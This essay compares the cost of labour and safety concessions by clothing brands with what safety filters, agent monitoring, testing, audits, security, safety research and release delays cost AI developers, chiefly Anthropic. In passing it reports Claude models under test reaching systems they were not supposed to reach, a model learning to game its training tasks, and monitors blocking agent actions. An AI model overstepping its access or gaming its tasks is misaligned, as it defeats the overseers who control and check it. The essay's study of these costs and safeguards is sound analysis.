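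Hachfeld and Eckerlein attribute the difference between cotton and wages to the buyers' bargaining power. It may also depend on who else faces the cost. Expensive cotton raises costs in every country, while a Bangladeshi pay rise raises them only in Bangladesh, and a buyer can threaten to order elsewhere. The distinction between industry-wide and unilateral costs therefore applies to countries as well as companies. The buyer's threat is probably weaker than it sounds, since Bangladesh has the lowest minimum wage of the major garment exporters and would still be cheap after a sizeable increase.

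A factory that cannot charge more can also make its staff work faster. One merchandiser said that workers who used to sew 200 T-shirts an hour now have to sew 250. That cuts the wage cost of each shirt by a fifth, which exactly offsets a 25% pay rise. The higher wage then costs the brand and the owner nothing, because the workers earn it by sewing more shirts an hour.

### Whether shoppers would pay

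Pollin, Burns and Heintz (2004), in *Global apparel production and sweatshop labour*, measured labour's share of the cost of producing clothes in the United States and Mexico, then calculated how much shop prices would have to rise to pay for substantially higher wages. The increases were small, mainly because labour's share is small, and were well within what American consumers had told pollsters they would accept. On Deloitte's figures, even doubling factory wages would add less than 6% to the price of a shirt. Pollin and colleagues also found no consistent trade-off between wage growth and employment growth.

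People who tell a pollster they would pay more may still buy the cheaper shirt. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, tested this in a large New York shop by labelling some goods as made under fair labour standards. Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10%. When the shop also raised their prices by 10% to 20%, sales rose by 16% to 33%. Some shoppers there were willing to pay more, but a brand that raised wages for its whole range would also need sales to customers who ignore labels. European clothing prices stayed roughly flat from 2001 until the inflation that followed the pandemic, and then rose by only 12%, while prices in general have risen by more than 70% since 2001. This doesn't suggest that retailers can easily charge more.

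If shoppers won't pay for a living wage, it is no longer cheap for the brand. Tripling the sewing wages on the $6 T-shirt costs 48 cents, while the wholesaler and retailer together make 30 cents of profit. Public Eye's *What makes up the price of a Zara hoody* estimates the costs of a hooded sweatshirt made in Turkey in 2018, which Zara sold for an average of €22.22 before tax. Inditex, Zara's owner, paid about €7.76 for it and made €4.20 in profit. Everyone who worked on it, from the cotton field to the printing shop, earned €2.08 between them. Living wages at every stage would have added €3.62, which is 16% of the price or 86% of Inditex's profit.

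Public Eye takes this as proof that Inditex could pay living wages without raising its prices. Inditex could do so, but only by giving up 86% of the profit on each hoody. The figures are a campaign group's estimates, because Inditex does not publish its purchase prices. By these estimates, the supplier could not have made the change alone, because the factory received €1.53 for cutting, sewing and packing each hoody, while a living wage for the half-hour of work would have come to €3.10.

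### Higher wages in Indonesia

In the 1990s, activists campaigned against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in the Indonesian factories that made their goods. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) tracked wages before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists had targeted. In the simplest version of this method, if pay rose by 60% at targeted plants and by 40% at similar plants elsewhere, the researcher attributes the extra 20 percentage points to the campaign. This overstates the campaign's effect if something else raised wages in the targeted places at the same time.

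The government was also raising the minimum wage in those years. In a 2004 version of their paper, Harrison and Scorse found that the law and the campaigns together raised unskilled workers' wages at targeted plants by 50% after inflation. In the final version, they also attributed large real wage gains to the campaigns. They found that investment and profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close, but that there was no significant effect on employment. According to the 2004 version, hiring at surviving plants made up for the jobs lost at plants that closed.

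These plants belonged to suppliers or foreign investors, and their falling profits suggest that the brands did not cover the full cost of the higher wages. Some plant owners lost their businesses, but neither the closures nor the fall in profits would appear in Nike's accounts. Someone who looked only at the companies that activists had named would have concluded that the concession cost very little.

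The unchanged employment may also have depended on growing demand. In *Improving the conditions of workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) found that in Indonesian manufacturing from 1990 to 1996, the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, while activism did not significantly reduce jobs in textiles, footwear and clothing. They explain the difference by growing demand for those products. A factory with plenty of orders can absorb a pay rise that would ruin it in a flat market, and European imports of cotton T-shirts have largely stagnated since about 2009.

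### Repairing factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building that housed clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The following month, brands and trade unions set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unlike the codes of conduct brands had written for themselves, it was legally binding. It sent independent engineers to inspect factories and check repairs. Anner (2018), in *Labor control regimes and worker resistance in global supply chains*, describes such agreements as making leading companies partly responsible for the cost of decent work.

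In 2016 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's lender to private companies, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that repairs would cost most Bangladeshi clothing factories between $100,000 and $250,000, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Report finds 2 major barriers to remediation in B'desh* (2016). Ecotextile News' *1 in 4 Bangladesh factories face major remediation costs* reported that about a quarter needed major structural work, which could cost $1.5 million in extreme cases.

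RMG Bangladesh, an industry news site, reported that factories and safety programmes had carried out $294 million of work across the industry in two years, that lenders had made $187 million available, and that $448 million was still unfunded. The total is $929 million, or about $246,000 for each of the 3,778 factories in the estimate. *Determining the True Cost of Remediating Bangladesh's RMG Sector*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the $448 million figure far too low, because the centre's researchers had counted more than 7,100 factories, many of them subcontractors outside any safety programme.

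Whether $250,000 is a lot depends on the company paying it. The brands in the Accord now buy about $26 billion of goods a year from some 2,200 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, an average of nearly $12 million from each. The table assumes that a factory earns 3% on its sales, as in the T-shirt example, and that its selling price is a third of the shop price, as in the Australian figures. The table is a rough guide because it compares repair costs from 2016 with purchases from 2026.

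| An average repair of $250,000 set against | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's profit for a year | $0.35 million | 71% |
| The brands' purchases from it in a year | $11.8 million | 2.1% |
| Shop sales of those clothes | $36 million | 0.7% |

If the brands had paid and spread the cost over ten years, it would have added about 0.2% to their purchasing bill each year. But the factories were expected to raise much of the money, and many had to borrow. Banks charged smaller companies 11% to 18% interest and larger ones 9% to 16%, according to the ILO's *Remediation financing in Bangladesh’s ready made garment sector*. At 15%, a year's interest on $250,000 is more than a tenth of the factory's annual profit in the table.

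Brands could have made this borrowing cheaper. The IFC wanted Western companies to guarantee its loans, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The cost of garment factory repairs in Bangladesh* describes as unlikely. When the IFC later arranged $50 million in affordable loans through local banks, the Accord contributed $250,000, roughly the price of repairing one factory. Brands did spend something, and the chair of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel programme, said in 2015 that its members had dedicated significant resources to safety. But in 2017, Quartz's *The international effort to fix Bangladesh’s deadly factories* still listed who pays for the repairs as one of the main obstacles.

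In return, brands in both programmes had promised to keep buying from Bangladesh at a time when they might have left. In a study reported on an LSE blog, researchers interviewed 152 Bangladeshi factory managers, and 81% named better safety as the industry's most important change since Rana Plaza. They also saw commercial advantages in it. Even an expensive repair may have been a good investment for a factory that would otherwise have lost its foreign customers, but a small subcontractor with no direct link to a brand could not count on that return.

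Factories have made most of the repairs. By October 2018 inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed that factories had corrected about 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. By the end of August 2026 the programme, now part of the International Accord, covered 1,759 Bangladeshi factories with 2.8 million workers. According to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*, inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 problems by then, and the factories had on average completed 81% of their repairs. Hundreds of factories still have dangerous faults. The Bangladeshi agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and the parties are preparing to negotiate a new one.

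### Which demands the brands granted

The anti-sweatshop movement has asked brands for some things that cost less than building repairs and others that cost more. A code of conduct costs a brand little beyond the writing and some inspections, and publishing a list of suppliers costs even less. Many brands have agreed to both, but the codes did little for workers. Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that witnessed the signing of the Accord, points out that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected virtually every Bangladeshi clothing factory where a fire or collapse killed large numbers of people. A code also leaves the supplier to pay for the expensive changes, such as a new staircase or higher wages.

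Supplier lists may have achieved more than they cost, because campaigners can use them to press further demands. In April 2026 campaigners were pressing the German brand Hugo Boss to rejoin the Pakistani branch of the Accord. The company's public list included eight main suppliers in Pakistan, and published inspection records showed that one of them had lockable gates and goods blocking its exits.

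Living wages are the expensive demand, and brands have endorsed them in principle but mostly refused them in practice. *Social Labeling and Supply Chain Reform* (Nova and Kline 2018) describes the Designated Suppliers Program, which would have required living wages and union rights in the factories that make clothes for American universities, and would have required brands to pay those factories fair prices. Several major universities endorsed the program, but the industry resisted strongly and nobody had put it into effect when Nova and Kline wrote. Later, several big brands signed an agreement with IndustriALL, a global federation of unions, promising to buy in ways that make living wages possible. But when Bangladeshi unions asked for a minimum wage of 23,000 taka in 2023, the vast majority of brands did not support them in public. Police put down the wage protests, at least four people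 died, and the government set the minimum at 12,500 taka.

| Demand | Who bears most of the cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct and supplier lists | Brands, for writing and checking; suppliers, for any real change | Widely granted; codes weakly enforced |
| Safety repairs under the Accord | Factories, helped by loans and continued orders | 300 brands signed up; repairs in Bangladesh 81% complete on average |
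| Living wages | Brands or their customers, since factories cannot afford them | Endorsed by many brands; not paid in Bangladesh |

The order is what one would expect if the cost to the brand decides the outcome. Brands signed the Accord even though the repairs were expensive. Cost alone cannot explain why they signed in 2013 and not earlier, because the disaster had made refusing very risky. So many brands signed together that none had to fear facing the extra expense alone, and they could sign without agreeing to pay for the repairs themselves.

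Cost is a weaker explanation of which brands stay in the International Accord. Lawler (2026), in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*, reported in September that the agreement had more signatories than ever. But FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* reported that two companies did not renew their membership of its Pakistani branch this year. LPP, a Polish group with more than 100 suppliers in Pakistan, may have left to save money. It paid less per T-shirt than any of the other five large brands in Hachfeld and Eckerlein's Bangladeshi data, though its shirts were also lighter than some. Hugo Boss, with only eight factories in Pakistan, presumably had little to save and may instead have thought that few people would notice.

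In November, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* (Lawler, 2026) reported that after new protests over Bangladesh's minimum wage, the Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, had asked all the brands that buy there to support the workers. A public statement would cost a brand almost nothing, but the brand might then find it harder to refuse its suppliers a higher price. If the average factory's $11.8 million of annual sales were all two-dollar T-shirts, tripling its workers' wages would cost $2.8 million a year, about eleven times the average repair bill and eight times the factory's profit. A brand could sign the Accord and leave its suppliers to borrow for the repairs, but no bank would lend a factory the money to pay a living wage every year.

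## What safety measures add to AI developers' running costs

Clothing brands left their suppliers to pay for most factory repairs. A frontier AI developer cannot easily do the same, because it trains its own models and runs them for its customers. It pays for its own filters, tests and protection against theft, and its accounts mix these costs with its other spending.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its accounts public in the autumn of 2026 as part of its application to sell shares on the stock market. It was close to listing when it filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Most of the figures below therefore come from Anthropic, which emphasizes safety more than most companies and may well spend more on it.

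The table uses Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which includes an estimate of the computing used for research. The operating losses are from Hindustan Times.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Computing to serve paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
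| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |

The remaining computing provides free access to Claude. The operating loss implies that research, development and administration together cost about $11.4 billion in the first half of 2026, including their computing. Accountants audit the full-year figures of a company that is going public, but usually not its half-year figures, so the 2026 column has probably not had a full audit.

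None of these lines is a safety budget. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The added cost of safety measures has to be worked out from scattered figures, and for several measures we can only make a rough guess at the upper limit.

### Filters

The filters, or classifiers, that screen requests and answers are themselves AI models. They have to process harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so their cost grows with the number of customers.

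The next table shows what filters would have cost Anthropic if they added an assumed 1%, 10% or 25% to the computing needed to serve paying customers. Anthropic's computing bill already includes its filters, so filters that add 10% account for one-eleventh of it.

| Computing added by filters | Cost, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue, first half of 2025 |
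|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 million | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | $216 million | 1.3% | 8% |
| 25% | $476 million | 2.9% | 18% |

The same filter took about six times as large a share of revenue in 2025 as in 2026, because Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 88 cents to 15 cents for every dollar its customers paid. An early-2025 estimate of the safety tax can therefore be far too high for 2026, even if nobody has improved the filter.

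Filters also stop some harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested their filters on chemistry questions from two standard tests of AI models. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those from GPQA, which are much harder. The researchers found that the filters refused little of the traffic from ordinary users, so the problem mainly affects specialists.

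Suppose advanced chemistry makes up 0.5% of a developer's requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 26% of those blocks 0.13% of all requests. The loss of revenue could be larger, because a drug company whose chemists have a quarter of their questions blocked may take all its business elsewhere. The developer could then lose closer to the whole 0.5%.

A developer can reduce these losses by spending more on computing. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions. Comparing filters by computing costs alone is therefore misleading, because the cheapest filter may also drive away the most chemists.

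A developer that enforces its rules loses revenue from customers who break them. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. Anthropic cut them off in August. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the company's revenue for those nine months as $33.2 billion, so these customers' share was between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, far more than any filter in the table costs.

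Not all of this should be counted as a safety tax. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that the rule-breakers probably included other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop them, regardless of its views on safety. Removing them also freed computing capacity that it could sell to other customers.

### Monitoring

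Developers also have to watch their own AI systems. Anthropic uses copies of Claude as agents to carry out long tasks such as writing code or running experiments. In August 2026, about 30,000 were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

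A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for another automatic check and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Ten employees could handle those 50 even if each took a full day. Almost all the expense must therefore be computing, which depends on the size of the monitoring model and how much it reads. At one cent per decision, a billion decisions a month would cost $10 million, about 0.2% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

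Monitoring also slows the agents down. The checks usually take seconds, and with 30,000 agents making a billion decisions a month, each agent makes one about every 80 seconds. A one-second wait per decision would take up a little over 1% of an agent's time, and a four-second wait 5%. These figures are rough because the count of decisions may include agents on other platforms. But monitoring also saves the company money when it stops an agent from deleting the wrong files.

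### Testing and outside audits

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Testers may run the same test hundreds or thousands of times, often on a version of the model without its usual filters.

In an April 2026 experiment, nine Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours on an AI safety problem and used about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate of about $22.50 an hour, 100,000 hours of testing would cost $2.25 million, or about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year. If a newer model cost ten times as much to run, the share would be about 0.1%.

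Staff would cost more than the 100,000 hours of computing. Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion on research, development and administration in the first half of 2026, excluding computing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September. That is about $1 million per employee for six months, though the spending covers more than pay. At that rate, a team of 50 testers would cost $50 million for six months, over 20 times as much as the computing.

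Testing became more laborious in the summer of 2026, after Claude models under test gained access to real computer systems they were not supposed to reach. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They should check before every test that the model is sealed off from the internet, and monitor it throughout. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision. The testers do some of this work, so a developer can pass on a little of the cost.

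Outside audits go further because they examine the company as well as the model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and other sensitive data, and let it interview researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic has separately promised to place outside evaluators inside its offices.

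Anthropic seems to have worried more about revealing secrets than about staff time. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

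The cost of an audit therefore depends on what the auditor may publish. If the company can black out whatever would help a rival, its main expense is staff time. An audit that outsiders could fully verify might reduce the company's lead, a loss that is harder to value. Johnston's point that nobody can price an audit until somebody has specified it applies here, because campaigners who ask for "independent audits" could mean either kind.

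### Legal requirements

Legislators have taken up disclosure and auditing too, in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Such a law costs a developer only as much as the extra work it requires. A company that already publishes safety reports might need a few more lawyers, while one that publishes nothing has to start from scratch. State bans on eggs from caged hens likewise cost the least for food companies that had already switched to cage-free eggs.

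Only a very large amount of paperwork would add significantly to the largest developers' running costs. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $163 million. At $1 million per employee for six months, a compliance department would need about 160 people, or 3% of the company, to cost that much.

Compliance costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue, since writing a safety report takes about as much work whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so compliance costs of $4 million would have taken 10% of it. The same costs would have taken 0.01% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies.

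### Protecting the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. To protect the weights, a developer limits which people and programs can access them and makes it hard to move large files off its network.

Anthropic has described one such effort. In early April 2026, having built a model that it thought well-funded attackers would want to steal, it put security ahead of other work across the company. Staff cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to the model weights, blocked all unapproved outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters, and retired old systems. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing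 most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

The 150 engineers were 2.8% of the headcount thezvi gives for September. Their share was probably higher in April, since a fast-growing company would have had fewer employees then. If the engineers were away for three months, their time cost about $75 million, or 0.6% of second-quarter revenue.

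The engineers' time is only part of the cost, because they would otherwise have built things to sell. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was $6.6 million per employee. On the extreme assumption that the company lost three months of that revenue for each absent engineer, the total would be about $250 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Any features that product teams did not build would be an additional cost.

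A loss of 2% of revenue is hard for outsiders to see in the accounts, because revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when most of the work took place. Growth slowed to a little under 50% in the third quarter. The missing features may have contributed to the slowdown, but thezvi blames it mostly on models that customers liked less than competitors' models.

Much of this spending would have made sense even for a company with no interest in AI safety, because anyone who stole the weights would have Anthropic's main product, and because customers expect reliability and privacy. So the 150 engineers are better evidence of what a security campaign costs than of what Anthropic gave up for safety. The effort was also temporary, although the restrictions it introduced will keep slowing some everyday work.

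Anthropic also repaired its training that same spring. Models learn partly by practising on many automatically marked tasks, which developers call environments, and a model can learn to cheat if a task is badly designed. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system for checking them, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model that had learned to game its tasks. Anthropic spent an average of $49 million a day on all its computing in the first half of the year, so repeating those three days must have cost well under $150 million. Some of that money also improved the product, because customers don't want a model that cheats.

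### Safety research

The clearest measurement of what safety measures add to running costs covers a single week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. In that week, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research done largely by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Anthropic published both figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

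If 6% was typical of the first half of 2026, and if "research and development" covers roughly the same computing as the last line but one of the first table, the cost was about $356 million. Different denominators give:

| Safety research computing ($356 million) set against | Size, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
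| All computing | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Research, development and administration | $11.4 billion | 3.1% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

Without the $356 million, the company's operating loss would have been about half as large.

Anthropic calls its percentages conservative and says computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figures also cover a week before Anthropic reported the summer's incidents and tightened its controls, so the share may have risen since. But nobody outside the company has checked the figures, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. It could classify a project that makes Claude follow instructions more reliably as either safety or product development.

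Anthropic has an incentive to show how much it does for safety in a blog post about openness, but in a prospectus, investors may prefer to read that safety costs little. thezvi thinks the company played down its willingness to pay real costs. It may have left out its safety research budget for that reason, or to keep the figure from competitors.

AI may be making this research cheaper. In the April experiment, the nine agents closed 97% of the problem's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At about $1 million per employee for six months, two researchers cost nearly $80,000 a week, over four times as much as the agents' computing. The experiment covered only one problem, chosen by the company that sells the agents. If the result holds more widely, though, safety research will need fewer people and more computing, which developers are short of.

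### The costs together

The next table compares the six-month cost estimates with Anthropic's finances in the first half of 2026. Anthropic supplied its accounts, its headcount, the number of engineers, the number of agent decisions and the 6% figure. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to lean towards overstating costs so that any measure that still looks cheap probably is.

| Measure | Basis | Cost | Share of revenue ($16.3 billion) | Share of computing budget ($8.95 billion) | Share of research, development and administration ($11.4 billion) |
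|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Assumed to add 10% to serving costs | $216 million | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Monitoring of agents | August's volume (self-reported); assumed one cent per decision | $60 million | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Assumed 50 staff and 100,000 hours of computing | $52 million | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Outside audits and legal disclosure | Assumed 50 staff | $50 million | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
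| Security | 150 engineers (self-reported), assumed away for three months | $75 million | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Safety research computing | 6% of research computing (self-reported, one week) | $356 million | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Total | | $809 million | 5.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

The total could be too low because it leaves out safety researchers' pay and the losses from wrongly refusing requests and not building some features. It could also be too high because it treats all security work as a safety measure and may count some monitoring twice, since Anthropic could have included that monitoring in its safety computing.

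Even so, 5% of revenue is more than 30 times the 0.02% to 0.15% of sales that cage-free eggs cost food companies. It is closer to the estimated 11% that a living wage for Bangladeshi garment workers would add to the price of a cheap T-shirt. Testing, disclosure and audits together cost about 0.6%, which is less than the cost of running a good filter.

Anthropic already spends this 5%, so agreeing to a campaign's demand that it keep doing so would not add to its costs, though it would give up the freedom to stop. But a rival with the same finances that used 2% of its research computing for safety would have to spend about $240 million more every six months, or 1.5% of its revenue, to match Anthropic's 6%.

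### When computing is scarce

All these percentages value computing at what Anthropic paid for it, which captures the full cost only if the company can buy as much as it wants at the same price. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in its filing that customers want more computing than it has, so running safety experiments leaves fewer chips to serve them.

Spending less on safety would also not save much money in the short run. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Many of these agreements require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity, according to Daily Sabah. So when Anthropic uses chips for safety, it mostly gives up other uses of those chips rather than money.

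In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.84 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. If the $356 million of safety computing had served customers at the same rate, it would have brought in another $2.4 billion.

| Value of the safety research computing | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic paid for it | $356 million | 2.2% |
| Renting the same amount again at twice the price (assumed) | $712 million | 4.4% |
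| Revenue it could have earned from customers | $2.4 billion | 15% |

The last row is too high, because the customers still waiting would probably pay less than those Anthropic already serves. Serving them might also require more staff and marketing. The middle row matters because a developer can sometimes rent extra capacity at short notice. Anthropic did so in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). As long as such capacity is available, safety work costs no more than replacing the chips it uses.

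Filters also look more expensive by this reasoning. A filter that adds 10% to the computing for each request costs 1.3% of revenue, but if the supply of chips is fixed and customers are queuing, switching it off would let the company serve 10% more requests. Scarcity has the opposite effect on the largest apparent loss, the 5% to 7% of revenue from customers Anthropic cut off in August. If others were waiting to use the same chips, the company may have lost very little.

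A developer might instead have used the chips to improve its next model. If progress were proportional to computing, giving up 6% of its computing would leave a developer about 22 days behind after a year. The loss would be smaller if researchers ran short of good ideas before they ran short of chips. But METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a three-week delay now loses it as much progress as a six-week delay did then.

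Safety measures that use a fixed share of computing have therefore been taking up a smaller share of revenue. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Setting aside 6% of research computing for safety became much easier to afford over that year, but it still held back other research at least as much as before.

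The cost to each developer would be smaller if every developer gave 6% of its research computing to safety. Each would lose only the extra sales and make slower progress. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if the industry agreed to slow down together.

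## What delay, withheld capability and pauses cost AI developers

A developer that sets aside 6% of its research computing for safety can still release its models on schedule and sell all their capabilities. Delayed releases, withheld capabilities and pauses disrupt the schedule or limit the product. The developer can then lose money because it sells less, pays for chips and staff it cannot fully use, and loses customers to rivals.

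### A later release

Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of what a month of delay could cost. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that the company's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Gulf News, also citing unnamed sources, gave a figure of $100 billion for the end of the year. Steady growth between those two figures would add $7 billion to the run rate each month.

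Suppose a late model stops this growth for all of August, and growth then resumes at its old pace. Anthropic would be one month behind for the rest of the year. It would earn $5.4 billion in August, a month's revenue at July's closing rate, but would miss out on the $8.0 billion it would otherwise have earned in December. The delay would therefore cost $2.6 billion, or 8% of the $34.4 billion the company would have taken in from August through December.

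Growth has since fallen short of that line. Anthropic reported in its own filing a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Steady growth towards $100 billion would have brought it to $86 billion by then. If the average pace from July to October continued, the run rate would end the year at nearly $92 billion. The same one-month standstill would then cost $2.0 billion, or 6% of the five months' revenue.

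Forecasts have erred in both directions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, which Anthropic passed by the end of October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a startling one-month rise but notes the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply.

The result depends much more on what customers do than on the exact run rate. The next table uses the updated figures and assumes growth continues at the same pace through 2027.

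| After a one-month standstill in August 2026 | Revenue lost by the end of 2026 | Revenue lost in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wait, and sales catch up at once | $0.2 billion | None |
| Growth resumes at its old pace but never catches up | $2.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| The same, and customers worth 5% of revenue leave for good | $3.2 billion | $8.6 billion |
| The same, and customers worth 10% of revenue leave for good | $4.4 billion | $11.8 billion |

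In the last row, a one-month delay reduces Anthropic's 2027 revenue by almost 10%. Anthropic could lose customers worth that much in a month because much of its revenue comes from very few customers. Two of them bring in about a fifth, according to *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026), so losing one might be enough.

Every row except the first probably overstates the cost of a single late model, because it assumes that growth stops completely. Some of a developer's growth comes from businesses still finding uses for the models it already sells, and that would continue during a delay. Anthropic could also absorb the loss. According to thezvi, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and $2.0 billion is 1.5% of that.

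Losing revenue hurts an AI developer's profits more than a clothing brand's. Anthropic mostly charges customers by usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. Unless the company finds another use for the chips this frees up, it loses nearly a dollar of profit for each dollar of lost revenue. It has usually had other uses for them, because computing capacity has been scarce.

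OpenAI had a delay of this kind before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because OpenAI had paused its work after a security incident and partly because it spent longer on safety. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion. If Astra raised sales by 10%, each week of delay would have cost OpenAI about $96 million, and four weeks a little under $400 million, or 0.8% of a year's revenue. Axios has reported a run rate closer to $70 billion, again from unnamed sources. That figure would raise the dollar cost by 40% and leave the percentage unchanged.

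### How long a lead lasts

The larger losses in the table depend on customers leaving, and customers have more reason to leave if a rival's model is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. It reported in 2026 that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept the lead for about seven weeks.

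At this rate of turnover, a developer that finishes the best model in the world and holds it back for a month gives up more than half the time it could typically expect to lead. If it waits two months, it may never lead at all. Johnston had this danger in mind when he argued that an AI company's losses from conceding to safety campaigns might have no clear upper limit.

If the lead changes every seven weeks, every developer spends most of its time behind, yet several have grown very quickly. Customers who switched to the leader each time would have changed supplier 17 times in 28 months. Some can do that easily because they send each request to whichever model is best. Others have built software around one company's model or negotiated long contracts, and will tolerate a weaker model for a while.

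Falling behind can slow a developer's growth, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Its revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research page. thezvi blames the slowdown mostly on less popular models. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought revenue to $28 billion, $11 billion more than Anthropic took in. Weaker models cannot explain that whole gap, since no company keeps growing at that rate for long and Anthropic was short of computing power.

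Even in this bad quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half. It released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and the sudden rise that Ehsan describes followed in October. Many customers had evidently stayed or were willing to come back. A one-month delay is therefore more likely to lead to a result between the first two rows of the table than between the last two. One company's experience in a growing market isn't conclusive, though, and customers might behave differently if a developer fell behind by a year.

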